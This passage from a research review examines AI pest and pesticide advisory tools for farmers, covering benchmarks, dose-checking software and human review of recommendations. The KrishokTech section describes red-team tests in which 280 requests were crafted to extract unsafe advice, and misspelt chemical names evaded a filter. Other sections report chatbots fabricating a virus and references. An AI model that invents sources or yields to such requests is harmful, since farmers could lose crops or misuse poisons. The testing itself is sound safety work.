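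Strey replied that Plantix follows integrated pest management, which combines biological and chemical methods and uses chemicals only when necessary. She said she would be happy to recommend a strong chemical if it would save a smallholder's crop. She also acknowledged that the company had ended up with a traditional business of buying, storing and reselling goods. HELM says it wants to reduce the misuse of crop protection products, and Plantix hopes that forecasting outbreaks will cut unnecessary spraying, according to GSMA.

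FAO reports that Plantix takes no commission on pesticide sales. This is compatible with FERN's account, because a wholesaler earns a margin instead. But a margin also grows with sales, and selling product placement beside the diagnosis creates a similar incentive.

*The exploratory assetization of a crop protection app*, a sociological study covering eight years, describes the same shift from spreading knowledge about alternatives to brokering sales for large agrochemical companies. It questions whether apps funded by venture capital can reduce pesticide use in the long run. But neither the study nor FERN's investigation measures how much farmers sprayed before and after adopting Plantix, so the evidence against the app is strong about its incentives but weak about its effects. A farmer who would have sprayed anyway may use less pesticide with a diagnosis, and one user in a company survey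 reported learning to apply the right amount.

### Is a dealer's advice any better?

Without an app, many farmers would get their advice from the shop that sells them pesticides. ISSCA, a centre at the crop research institute ICRISAT, describes smallholders who rely on local traders for both advice and products where there are few extension officers.

Complaints about traders' advice are common. CGIAR's *Artificial intelligence to track pests and diseases in India* quotes a digital extension specialist who believes that traders often trick farmers. A farmer near Hyderabad told the journalist Willmer that traders sometimes recommended doses that were too high or products that failed, so he had to buy another. He said his cotton yield rose from 20 to 30 bags per acre after eight months of using Plantix, though weather and other changes could explain some of that increase.

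These accounts are weak evidence because they come from a satisfied user and from people connected with ICRISAT, which helped to develop Plantix. None of them measures how often dealers are wrong, so they can't show whether an app is more reliable. The Chuzhou case is evidence in favor of dealers, since the local pesticide shop knew that fomesafen would harm sesame. Dealers profit from sales, but they know which products are available locally and may hear from angry customers when one fails.

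### Do farms benefit from advice based on photographs?

The best trial of photo-based advice used human agronomists rather than AI. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) covers 100 villages in the Indian state of Haryana and 157 in Kenya over three seasons. In half the villages, chosen at random, farmers could have photographs of their crops sent to agronomists, who replied with personal advice. In the others, farmers received generic advice based on their sowing dates. The table shows how farmers offered personal advice differed from the rest.

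| Outcome | Difference with photo-based advice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, both countries | −2% | No |
| Self-reported crop damage, both countries | +0.4 percentage points | No |
| Insecticide costs, India | +8% | No |
| Insecticide costs, Kenya | −24% | Yes |

The margin of error on yield runs from a loss of about 7% to a gain of about 2%, so a large average gain is unlikely. Spending on fungicides and herbicides didn't change significantly in either country. The fall in Kenyan insecticide costs is encouraging, but the researchers compared more than 30 outcomes in each country, and one or two would probably pass the significance test by chance.

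India was a poor test of the idea because only 10–27% of invited farmers enrolled, depending on the season and crop, and at most 7% of the personal messages addressed a problem that the agronomist had seen in the photographs. Many messages said only that the crop looked healthy. In Kenya, a trained farmer in each village took the photographs, and more than half of the messages addressed a specific problem, but yields didn't improve there either.

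Farmers who received personal advice were no more likely than the others to think it suited their crop. Ceballos and colleagues conclude that developers should first make sure farmers read and understand the messages. An AI system could answer faster than the agronomists, who usually took up to two days, but farmers would still need to read and understand its messages. The trial can't show whether photo-based advice is better than no advice, because both groups received advice.

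Evidence on AI tools themselves is weaker. In a Plantix survey of 416 users, 20% reported higher production and 17% higher income. One of the company's investors sponsored the survey, and it had no comparison group. The Kenyan pilot of the Nuru app was due to finish in April 2023, but ATAI has yet to report its results.

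## How often is the treatment advice wrong, and which errors can software catch?

Nobody has measured how often farmers get wrong treatment advice from AI systems. Researchers have tested the advice on prepared questions, and the scores depend heavily on the kind of question. Several systems score above 95% on general agronomy, but four chatbots scored between 19% and 43% on questions about herbicide labels. Software can catch most wrong doses before the advice reaches a farmer, but it can't tell when the advice is a correct treatment for a disease the plant doesn't have.

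### Tests scored by experts

In *Battle of the Bots*, an article from GROW, a US network of weed scientists, four extension scientists put 24 questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and ExtensionBot, a non-profit chatbot that draws on US extension publications. They rated each answer from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). The article is undated, but DeepSeek only became popular in early 2025, so the test probably took place that year or later.

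ChatGPT earned 60% of the possible points, and the other three earned between 51% and 56%. ChatGPT's score reflects an average rating of 1.8, slightly below "good", rather than a 40% error rate. The best and worst chatbots were only about six points apart out of 72, so the ranking could easily change in a second test. One of the scientists noted that the chatbots often gave a different answer when a question was repeated.

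ExtensionBot scored 43% on reading herbicide labels, and the other three chatbots scored 19–33%. Most of these answers were incomplete rather than false. All four chatbots correctly said that farmers can use clethodim, a grass herbicide, in alfalfa. But each left out something important, such as which grasses clethodim doesn't control or which products weaken it when mixed in the same tank, and none told the user to read the label.

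Some answers contained errors that could lead a farmer to lose a season's crop. DeepSeek recommended metribuzin against atrazine-resistant pigweed, wrongly describing it as having a different mode of action. Both herbicides block the same step in photosynthesis, so weeds that survive one may survive the other, depending on the type of resistance. DeepSeek gave no source that the farmer could have used to check the claim.

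Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) describes a smaller, informal review. Two staff members asked eight AI systems ten questions about growing cucumbers and compared the answers with the service's recommendations. Grok 3 and the free version of Gemini did relatively well. Other systems gave unclear or incomplete answers, and some of the advice was potentially harmful under local conditions. The article includes no scores and doesn't describe the harmful answers, so it is hard to judge how serious they were. It also promotes the service's own AI assistant, which gives Penn State an interest in the result.

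These problems go back to the first popular chatbots. In a 2023 *Nature Food* study, Asaf Tzachor and colleagues tested ChatGPT with the 3.5 and 4.0 models. According to *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), a Reichman University release, ChatGPT's pesticide advice on fall armyworm was ambiguous, and it gave Nigerian cassava growers the wrong timing for herbicides. Newer models have replaced both versions, and the later reviews suggest that these models have far more knowledge but still have trouble with labels and local conditions.

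### A more favourable study

Wyckhuys (2025) reached a more positive view in *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection*, a study for FAO. In mid-2025, he asked the free versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek how well non-chemical methods control nine major pests, weeds and diseases. The methods included predatory insects, microbes that kill pests, and plant extracts.

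Both chatbots were broadly right. For example, they estimated that predators reduce insect pests in the field by an average of 73% to 85%, depending on the pest, compared with a published average of 73%. Wyckhuys concludes that chatbots could support decisions on farms if people check the answers carefully.

The details were much less reliable. Both chatbots said that two microbes control the silverleaf whitefly, although nobody has reported that either affects it. DeepSeek also invented a whitefly virus and gave references for it. Where both chatbots gave a field result for the same method, one's figures explained less than 3% of the variation in the other's, so at least one of them must often have been far off.

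The conclusion is reasonable for the question Wyckhuys asked. A farmer can decide whether predators are worth protecting from a rough answer, since it makes little difference whether they remove 70% or 80% of the pests. But spraying requires the exact product, crop and dose, which are the kind of details the chatbots got wrong. An invented microbe also does less damage than a real herbicide on the wrong crop, because the farmer can't buy a microbe that doesn't exist.

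### Why textbook questions give higher scores

The highest scores come from AI AgriBench, a benchmark from a consortium led by the University of Illinois. According to the Center for Digital Agriculture's January 2026 announcement, *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*, the questions come from US extension publications. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers. Experts reviewed 951 of them, and the consortium kept 416. Three other language models score each system's answers against the reference answers.

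The consortium reports on the technical site, AI-AgriBench, that several systems score above 95% for accuracy and more than half score above 90%. Retrieval, in which software searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds, made no significant difference. The systems did about as well on 146 questions from documents published after September 2024, so they probably weren't just repeating their training data.

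These scores are weak evidence about the quality of pesticide advice because the current version leaves out product choice and any decision that depends on a farm's own data. The model that wrote the questions was also instructed to avoid references to particular regions, although each country approves pesticides separately. A system could therefore score 95% using general facts, such as that fungicides mostly protect healthy leaves, and still be unable to identify which ones a tomato grower in Kenya may legally use.

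According to IFPRI's *Beyond the model*, agricultural benchmarks are hard to compare because they use different data and criteria. For example, the 60% from the weed scientists and the 95% from AI AgriBench differ in the questions asked, who scored the answers and what a point means.

### Matching the chemical and the dose

*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) is a stricter test of treatment advice, built from 284 official publications on farming in Bangladesh. Each reference answer is copied word for word from a publication, and a separate list records every chemical the answer names. An answer is correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all match the list. An answer that names a chemical not on the list counts as unsupported.

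The team tested six models, first with the question alone and then with the correct passage from the publication as well.

| Model | Correct, question alone | Unsupported chemical, question alone | Correct, with passage | Unsupported chemical, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 43.6% | 15.9% | 51.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38.7% | 9.8% | 54.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.9% | 9.5% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
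| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.3% | 2.0% | 41.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 5.5% |
| KrishokChat-4B, trained by the team | 35.5% | 9.0% | 35.0% | 6.1% |

The two small models, Qwen and Llama, rarely named an unsupported chemical from memory because they rarely named any chemical. When given the passage, they answered more often and also named unsupported chemicals more often. Most of the models were tested on the same 346 questions, but GPT-OSS-120B's percentages fit a set of 243, so its results aren't strictly comparable.

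Even when the right passage was supplied, 4% to 7% of answers named an unsupported chemical. A real service would probably do worse, because its software has to find the passage first.

The share of correct answers is harder to interpret. After a second round of training, the team's own model named slightly more of the right chemicals than before but got none of the 346 questions right from memory, probably because it had started writing doses in a form the scoring didn't accept. An unsupported chemical isn't always a bad one either. For rice blast, for example, the publication recommended mancozeb at 2 grams per litre, and a model recommended carbendazim at 5 grams per litre. The scoring shows that the publication didn't support the model's advice, but not whether carbendazim would have worked.

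KrishokChat also tests whether a model withholds advice when it should. In 51 of 323 questions, the model should refuse, for example when a farmer asks for a pesticide before anyone has identified the pest. In the other 272, an important detail is missing and the model should ask for it. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, responded as intended in 23.8% of cases. The team's own model did so in one case. Its training data had always included an answer, which probably taught it to answer everything.

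If several details are missing, the model should ask for the one that best separates the possible diagnoses. Reza and colleagues rank six details, with the crop first, the symptom second and previous chemical use last. This order makes sense for most infections, but a model that followed it would rarely ask about previous chemical use, which is the question that reveals herbicide injury like that in the tobacco fields.

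### A tenfold dose error

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain dangerous advice. DG-EVAL, from Digital Green, therefore splits each answer into individual facts and compares them with facts that agricultural experts have checked. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to calculate recall and precision for the facts in an answer.

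An answer with nine correct facts and one dose that is ten times too high has a precision of 90%, so DG-EVAL also looks for contradictions and grades their severity.

| Difference from the expert fact | Grade |
|---|---|
| The opposite instruction, such as "water daily" against "avoid daily watering" | High |
| Ranges of numbers that don't overlap | High |
| Quantities that differ more than twofold | Medium to high |
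| Ranges that overlap by less than half | Medium |
| A different method for the same goal | Not a contradiction |

In Singh and colleagues' example, the expert fact is to spray a particular formulation of the insecticide imidacloprid at 0.5 ml per litre of water, but the answer gives 5 ml per litre, a high-severity contradiction. A farmer with a 15-litre knapsack sprayer would add 75 ml instead of 7.5 ml, which could scorch the crop and contaminate the surroundings.

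Training GPT-4o mini on the expert facts raised its recall from 26.2% to 50.3%, so even the trained model left out about half of what the experts considered important. Precision fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. Correct facts that the experts didn't mention also lower precision, so this doesn't mean that almost half of the model's facts were false.

On 200 pesticide questions, trained models contradicted the experts in 1.4% of cases and untrained ones in 3.2%, or about three contradictions against six. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Singh and colleagues call the result preliminary. No version had more than two contradictions involving a dose more than double the recommended one.

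DG-EVAL can find a contradiction only where the experts gave a comparable fact, so those rates may look more reassuring than they should next to the other tests. If the experts recommended one herbicide and the answer recommended another that kills the crop, the grading could treat the second as a different way to reach the same goal rather than as a contradiction.

Singh and colleagues accept the lower precision because they consider it riskier to leave out a safety precaution or a dose than to add a slightly imprecise recommendation. That reasoning is fair for advice on sowing or fertiliser but much less convincing for pesticides, since an extra herbicide killed the sesame in Chuzhou.

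### Checking the advice before the farmer gets it

These tests all measure advice after a model has produced it. A service can also check each recommendation before sending it. Suppose a model has drafted advice to spray a tomato crop with a fungicide against Septoria leaf spot, at 2 grams per litre. In this invented example, the label allows the product on tomatoes against Septoria, at no more than 2 kilograms per hectare and with a pre-harvest interval of seven days. The software could work through these steps:

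1. **Ask for missing information.** The software needs the crop, the country and the expected harvest date. If the grower doesn't give them, it recommends no pesticide.
2. **Look up the product in the national register.** A registered product is one that the country's regulator has approved for a given crop and use. The software has to match the exact product, because one brand name can cover several strengths.
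3. **Compare the crop and the disease with the label.** Approval for potatoes doesn't make a product legal on tomatoes.
4. **Check the dose.** The draft gives a dose per litre and the label gives a limit per hectare, so the software multiplies the concentration by the amount of water. At 800 litres per hectare, 2 grams per litre comes to 1.6 kilograms, which is allowed. At 1,500 litres it comes to 3 kilograms, which isn't.
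5. **Check the pre-harvest interval.** If the grower plans to pick in five days, the software rejects the spray.
6. **Require a source.** The software checks that the cited document contains the product, crop and dose, and that it is current and applies in the grower's country.

If a step fails, the software can remove the recommendation or refer the grower to a person. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, propose similar rules. Their model must cite a label or official document for pesticide advice, must not recommend off-label doses or unclear mixtures, and must refer the user to a local expert if evidence is insufficient. They have not yet tested a model under these rules.

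The third step would probably have stopped the Chuzhou plan, since fomesafen is a soybean herbicide and the app had the crop's name. But the check works only if the software stores approved crops and doses as separate, searchable entries. Labels are long and sometimes contradictory, and the chatbots in the weed scientists' test read them badly. Having people enter the label data once is safer than having a model interpret the label each time a farmer asks.

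### KrishokTech, a working example

KrishokTech, a Bengali advisory system covering six crop groups, including rice, potato and wheat, uses several of these checks. A language model only drafts the answer, while fixed rules determine which questions reach the model and which doses reach the farmer (Reza, Maria and colleagues, *KrishokTech*, 2026).

The software first converts regional words and Latin spellings in the farmer's question into standard Bengali terms, and refers requests about certain dangerous chemicals, such as the herbicide paraquat, to a telephone helpline. If a farmer asks for a treatment without naming the crop, it offers a list of crops to choose from. If the farmer's photograph appears to show rice but the question is about potatoes, it gives no chemical advice until the farmer confirms the crop. It then searches about 2,100 passages of official guidance for that crop,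 and the model writes a draft. Finally, a checking program compares every dose in the draft with the passages and the permitted ranges, and deletes any sentence whose dose they don't support.

| Control | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refer dangerous requests | 85 dangerous requests with unusual spelling or wording, 15 harmless ones | Referred all 85 and none of the harmless ones |
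| Ask for the crop | 200 real questions from farmers, 30 without a crop | Stopped all 30 and let the other 170 through |
| Confirm the crop | 454 cases in which the text and the photograph disagreed, 454 in which they agreed | Caught 453, with no false alarms |
| Delete unsupported doses | 118 dose errors inserted into 38 correct answers | Removed 114, and kept all 38 original answers |

Without the spelling step, the software recognised only one of the 85 dangerous requests, because farmers may type "parakwat" or describe a chemical indirectly. But the researchers made up these requests themselves, and real farmers will use spellings that aren't on the list.

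Adding fixed rules to safety instructions would also have worked better than the instructions alone. The researchers sent the model 280 requests designed to draw out unsafe advice. With an ordinary prompt, 147 succeeded. A prompt with safety instructions cut this to 30, and the rules would have stopped 17 of those before they reached the model, leaving 13, or 4.6% of all the requests. The researchers ran each prompt only once and used a program to judge the replies, so the exact figures could shift.

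The dose check did worse in a larger test. Reza and colleagues created 350 errors from 88 passages of official guidance, and the program caught 296 (84.6%).

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Dose too high | 100% (76 of 76) |
| Dose too low | 100% (67 of 67) |
| Wrong chemical | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 73% |
| Invented pre-harvest interval | 65% |

The program caught every number that was simply too high or too low, so the 54 errors it missed must all have been of the other three kinds. A wrong unit can be worse than a tenfold overdose, since writing kilograms for grams multiplies the dose by a thousand. An invented pre-harvest interval is harder for a farmer to notice, because nothing happens to the crop and the problem appears only if an inspector tests the harvest.

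The researchers inserted all of these errors, and a language model's own mistakes may look different. Three people, one of them an extension officer, also rated 47 answers that the model itself had written with the safety instructions. They judged 46 to be safe and useful and one to be harmless but vague. This is encouraging, but 47 answers are too few to rule out a rate of one dangerous mistake in 20 answers.

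Deleting a sentence can also leave the farmer to guess the dose, if the draft names the product in one sentence and gives the dose in the next. Shortening answers to fit text messages raises a similar problem. When the researchers cut 100 long answers to 160 characters each, 61 kept both the dose and the chemical name. The scoring program recognised a chemical name in only 67 of the original answers, so shortening removed less information than the figure of 61 suggests, but some farmers would still get a dose with no product.

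### Right product, wrong disease

None of these checks can correct the diagnosis. If a system mistakes bacterial spot on a tomato for Septoria leaf spot and recommends chlorothalonil, the recommendation can pass every check even though chlorothalonil does not control the bacterium. The product can be registered and approved for use against Septoria on tomatoes, the dose can be within the permitted limit, and a current official document can support the recommendation.

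KrishokTech's dose check compares the draft with whatever passages the search found, so a dose for another disease of the same crop can pass. Restricting the search to the correct crop removed nearly all the passages about other crops, but the first five passages included the right disease for only 20 of 120 questions with a known disease. The reported hit rate for the same search method on 400 questions is 94%, presumably with a looser definition of a hit.

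If a system names the right disease in 75% of cases, and the treatment is right in 90% of those, then about 68% of its recommendations are right for the plant. Perfect software checks would raise this to 75%, while perfect diagnosis without any checks would raise it to 90%. The real figures would be a little higher because some diseases, such as Septoria and early blight, are treated the same way, so a wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right treatment.

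Other mistakes fall between these extremes, and catching them depends on what the farmer tells the system.

| Mistake | Can software catch it? |
|---|---|
| Product not approved for the crop | Yes, with a complete register |
| Dose too high or too low | Yes, if it knows the amount of water |
| Harvest too soon after spraying | Yes, if it knows the harvest date |
| Crop too young for the product | Only if the farmer reports the growth stage |
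| Products that don't mix safely | Only where the label or another source lists the mixture |
| Pest resistant to the product | Rarely, without local resistance reports |
| Spray that isn't worth the cost | Rarely, without knowing how far the disease has spread |
| Wrong disease | No |

Self-consistency, which compares several answers from one model, doesn't help with the last row either, because the answers often share the same mistake.

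### Labels that are out of date

A check against a register or label is only as reliable as the copy the software uses, and the label that applies is the one on the container. Michael Flessner, one of the scientists in the GROW test, said that many versions of each herbicide label circulate online, which probably contributed to the chatbots' errors.

Singh and colleagues estimate that pesticide approvals and resistance patterns change within one to three years, and they note that their method doesn't account for this. It trains the facts into the model, so a developer would have to retrain the model each time an approval changed. KrishokTech keeps its guidance outside the model, and rebuilding the search index after a change takes about 0.2 seconds. But its passages come from manuals published between 2022 and 2024, so some of the oldest may already be out of date. The dose check can't detect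 outdated guidance because it treats those passages as correct.

KrishokTech also doesn't check the legal status of every chemical. Its rules block a fixed list of dangerous chemicals, so a product that the regulator banned last month would pass until somebody added it to the list.

Even an up-to-date register may not match the product a farmer already has. A product bought two years ago may differ in strength from the version now on sale, so the current dose could be wrong for the old one. KrishokTech records the crop, growth stage, location, symptoms and type of question, but not the product that the farmer already owns.

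## How can practitioners review and override a recommendation?

An override is a person's decision to reject or change an automated diagnosis or recommendation. People can step in at four points. Stepping in earlier protects more farmers but takes more staff time.

| When a person steps in | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice goes out | Extension officer | Officers spend time on correct advice too |
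| When the system defers a case | Extension officer or pathologist | Confident mistakes never reach a person |
| When the farmer questions the advice | Farmer, sometimes with an officer | The farmer has to notice that something is wrong |
| In later audits of samples | Agronomists | The first farmer may already have sprayed |

### An officer's check before the advice goes out

Ghana's Pezego-HITL (the letters stand for "human in the loop") puts an extension officer between the AI and the farmer. *Pezego-HITL* describes a process with five steps:

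1. A farmer or officer reports a pest problem through the app. The system uses the pest, crop, growth stage, weather and district.
2. Software looks for a similar earlier case that an officer approved. If it finds one, the system reuses that advice and skips the next two steps.
3. Otherwise, software looks up the permitted products in a pesticide database, and a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, drafts advice from them.
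4. The same model, under separate instructions, critiques the draft. It checks that the products are on Ghana's register, that the dose is safe for the growth stage and that no regional ban applies. If it finds a violation, it returns an error code and instructions for a rewrite.
5. An extension officer for the area approves or edits the draft. The app marks the report as verified, and the officer's corrections update the store of approved cases.

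Reusing approved advice saves time but weakens the review. The crop, pest and category of growth stage must match exactly. The system then calculates a score:

similarity = 0.6 × location match + 0.4 × damage match

The system reuses the advice if the score is at least 0.83. With a perfect location match, a damage match of 0.58 is enough. The score does not include the harvest date or earlier sprays, so advice that was safe on one farm could lead another farmer to spray too close to harvest.

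It is also unclear whether an officer sees the reused advice. The researchers write that officers verify recommendations before farmers receive them, but also that the system answers matching cases immediately. If the second description is right, the only human check took place when an officer approved the advice for a different farm.

### What the Ghana evaluation found

Officers reviewed 135 reports during training sessions. They accepted the advice in 116 (85.9%) and made substantive changes to 19. Sixteen of the 19 involved the pesticide or its dose, such as adding a local brand name or the amount for a knapsack sprayer. Nine involved safety instructions, and nine involved field checks or non-chemical methods.

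The researchers count accepted advice as correct but report no independent check of the same cases, so any mistake that an officer missed counts as a success. But some of the 19 changes added detail to advice that wasn't wrong. The 85.9% is best read as the share of drafts that satisfied the officers.

In a larger test without officers, the researchers ran 1,240 simulated reports through the system, and GPT-5.5 Pro judged whether the advice followed the pesticide rules. The full system complied in 94% of cases, compared with 89% for a version with the critique but no reuse of approved cases, and 62% for the drafting model alone. The store of approved cases supplied 59.6% of the answers. The compliance scores don't measure whether the system identified the pest correctly.

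The researchers compared the judge with the officers on the 135 training reports. The judge flagged 16 of the 19 reports that the officers changed and two that they accepted. These counts give an agreement rate of 96%, but the published figure is 91.9%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

In a survey of 30 officers, 14 agreed that they had noticed the AI making mistakes. The researchers describe this as mistakes in nearly half of the cases, but nearly half is the share of officers who noticed mistakes, and an officer who saw one mistake in 50 reports would have agreed too. Of 36 farmers, 34 said that an officer's check made them trust the advice more. A careless approval is therefore more dangerous than no approval, because the farmer is less likely to question the advice.

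### Sending risky questions to a person

Tilva, an AI assistant that Penn State University launched in January 2026, answers most questions itself. It draws mainly on the university's extension publications and can identify pests and diseases from photographs. According to Penn State Extension, Tilva routes high-risk questions to extension educators and prompts some users to contact their county office when the stakes are high.

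Users can give each answer a thumbs up or down and add a comment, and educators investigate the reasons for the ratings. Staff also review responses continually, according to Penn State Extension's *About Tilva™* (2026). None of these descriptions defines a high-risk question or gives the number sent to educators, so it is hard to judge how much protection this routing offers. Software can also miss a risky question, as KrishokTech did with misspelt pesticide names before its developers added a spelling step.

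Growers' ratings are a poor measure of whether a diagnosis is right. A grower can tell at once whether an answer is clear, but may not know for two weeks whether the spray worked. Asking for a second rating then would help, although some plants recover untreated and others die despite the right treatment.

### When the farmer doesn't follow the advice

Farmers often override recommendations by ignoring them. In *Adoption and Compliance of AI-Enabled Pest Advisories*, Kumar, Prusty and colleagues (2025) studied India's National Pest Surveillance System, which combines AI with expert validation, in 30 districts of Odisha. The system issued 851 advisories during the study, and farmers followed 418 of them (49%).

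Farmers were more likely to follow cheap and simple advice. For bacterial leaf blight in rice, they followed all 26 advisories to drain the field, but none of the three that recommended copper or antibiotic sprays. For the yellow stem borer, a rice insect, they followed 46% of the low-severity advisories, which recommended traps and parasitic wasps, and one of the ten high-severity advisories, which recommended insecticide.

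Kumar and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the cost and complexity of the treatments. Farmers reported their own behaviour, and the researchers chose villages where people already used the system, so uptake elsewhere may be lower. The study also doesn't show whether farmers were wrong to ignore the advice, since some may have been right that the crop didn't need spraying.

A service can learn from these decisions only if farmers can explain them. Pezego's app has a button for calling the officer, and 34 of the 36 farmers in the survey found it helpful for urgent problems. A call also lets the officer ask about things the photograph doesn't show.

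### Auditing a service with millions of answers

Checking every answer in advance is impractical for a service the size of FarmerChat, so its agronomists check a selection. By June 2026, the service had given more than 8 million answers to over 1.6 million farmers, according to Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale*.

In the process Singh and colleagues describe, reviewers give priority to common questions, unusual questions, low-confidence answers and answers that earlier reviewers had flagged. For the study's data, four experts with five to ten years' experience scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance. They marked the errors and wrote a corrected version, which was later used as training material.

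To keep scoring consistent, two reviewers independently score 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles any disagreement of more than one point. Another 10% of the queue repeats answers that reviewers have already scored, to show whether their standards are drifting. Answers that recommend a banned pesticide or omit required safety instructions are excluded from the training material. Reviewers agreed on more than 90% of doses and other quantities, but less often on matters such as organic versus chemical treatment, where both options can be reasonable.

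By March 2026, reviewers in four countries had checked more than 25,000 question-and-answer pairs, about 0.3% of the 8 million answers. The share may have been higher when the service was smaller. O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming* reported in 2024 that Digital Green manually reviewed 15% of its usage logs. The figures may count different things, since reading a log takes much less time than correcting an answer.

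Reviewing doubtful answers helps find mistakes, but a service needs a random sample that includes confident answers to estimate how common mistakes are. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no dangerous mistake, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

### What the reviewer needs to see

An officer who gets only one photograph and the system's diagnosis can do little more than agree or guess. A useful review screen would include the following information.

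| Information | How it can change the decision |
|---|---|
| Several photographs, including the whole plant and both upper and lower leaves | Some diseases show only on certain leaves |
| Crop, variety and growth stage | A herbicide can be safe for rice at four leaves and harmful at two |
| Recent weather and the forecast | Septoria spreads in warm, wet weather, and rain can wash off a spray |
| Sprays on this crop and the previous one | Herbicide injury can look like a virus, and repeating a mode of action breeds resistance |
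| Planned harvest date | The pre-harvest interval may rule out a product |
| Rival diagnoses | One product may work on both likely diseases, or on neither |
| Source of the treatment advice | The officer can check the crop and dose in the original document |

Much of the information needed to review a recommendation has to come from the farmer. *Kissan-Dost* (2026), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot that uses soil sensors, quotes a farm manager who said the chatbot "has to be informed about the stage of the crop". The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* describes a study in which researchers occasionally adjusted the AI's recommendations because of conditions on the farm.

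The system's own diagnosis should probably appear last. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. An AI model had deferred all the photographs because it was unsure. People were more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but weren't shown its answer.

The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI's hidden answer was right only half the time, which made it useless as advice. An AI's answers may not be much more accurate for the plant diagnoses it defers, since those are the ones it is least sure of.

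*Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports the same approach. It found that combining a person's independent judgement with the AI's gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. An officer could therefore look at the photographs and farm details and record a diagnosis before opening the system's list of candidates. This takes a little longer, but it also gives the service an unbiased record of how often the officer and the system agree.

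### Do reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. The evidence for this bias in agriculture is anecdotal. For example, the sesame farmer in Chuzhou came to rely completely on his app. No one inserted wrong advice among the Ghanaian officers' 135 drafts to test whether they would catch it.

The evidence from medical image reading is better. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

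| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions after the first ten were wrong 30% of the time, which isn't unusual for plant diagnosis, as the best system in Digital Green's comparison failed to give the expected name for 27% of farmers' photographs.

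A real product had a similar effect in a 2026 study by University of Nottingham researchers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers found 71% of a set of cancers on their own, but only 39% when they used an AI tool that had missed them. When the tool wrongly marked a harmless area, the readers correctly cleared more cases than they had without it. If officers behave the same way, a wrong "healthy" result will mislead them more often than a disease name that doesn't fit the spots.

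Time pressure may worsen the errors people make when they review AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 medical specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. Specialists with more experience relied on the AI less.

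AI advice can improve accuracy on average even when some of it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects did not depend on the AI's error rate, the AI would help on average as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points from right advice and lost 9.6 to wrong advice, the break-even point would be about 42%. A plant diagnosis system can fall below that level on a rare disease or an unfamiliar crop.

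The design of the review screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A screen that lets an officer approve a recommendation with one tap but requires typing to disagree would have this problem.

Services can measure automation bias by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the review queue and removing them before they reach a farmer. If this showed that officers notice 60% of the drafts that need changing, the 19 changes in Ghana would imply that about 32 of the 135 drafts needed changing and about 13 of those were missed.

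### How overrides can correct a system, and mislead it

A recorded override is useful to developers only if it includes the reason. Most of the Ghanaian officers' changes were to products and doses, so a developer who treated them as corrections of wrong diagnoses would retrain the wrong part of the system.

| Reason for the override | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Wrong disease | Confirm it, ideally with a laboratory test, then add the photographs to the training or test set |
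| Wrong dose or unapproved product | Correct the pesticide data and look for other advice that used the same entry |
| Product not sold locally | Update the list of local products and leave the diagnosis alone |
| Harvest too close, or product used too recently | Ask the farmer about it before drafting the advice |
| Officer unsure and being cautious | Get a second opinion, and don't use the case for training yet |

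Corrections can also spread mistakes. In Pezego, an officer's edit can change the advice that the system later reuses, so one wrong dose could reach many farmers before anyone notices. Requiring a second officer to approve any text the system will reuse would reduce this risk with little extra work.

Acceptances are even less reliable than corrections, because an officer who sees the system's answer first may simply confirm it. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a study of eye images, acknowledges this risk in its own method, which requires two clinicians to review flagged images. The study hasn't measured how often clinicians confirm a wrong label. Training a model on wrong labels that clinicians have confirmed reinforces its mistakes.

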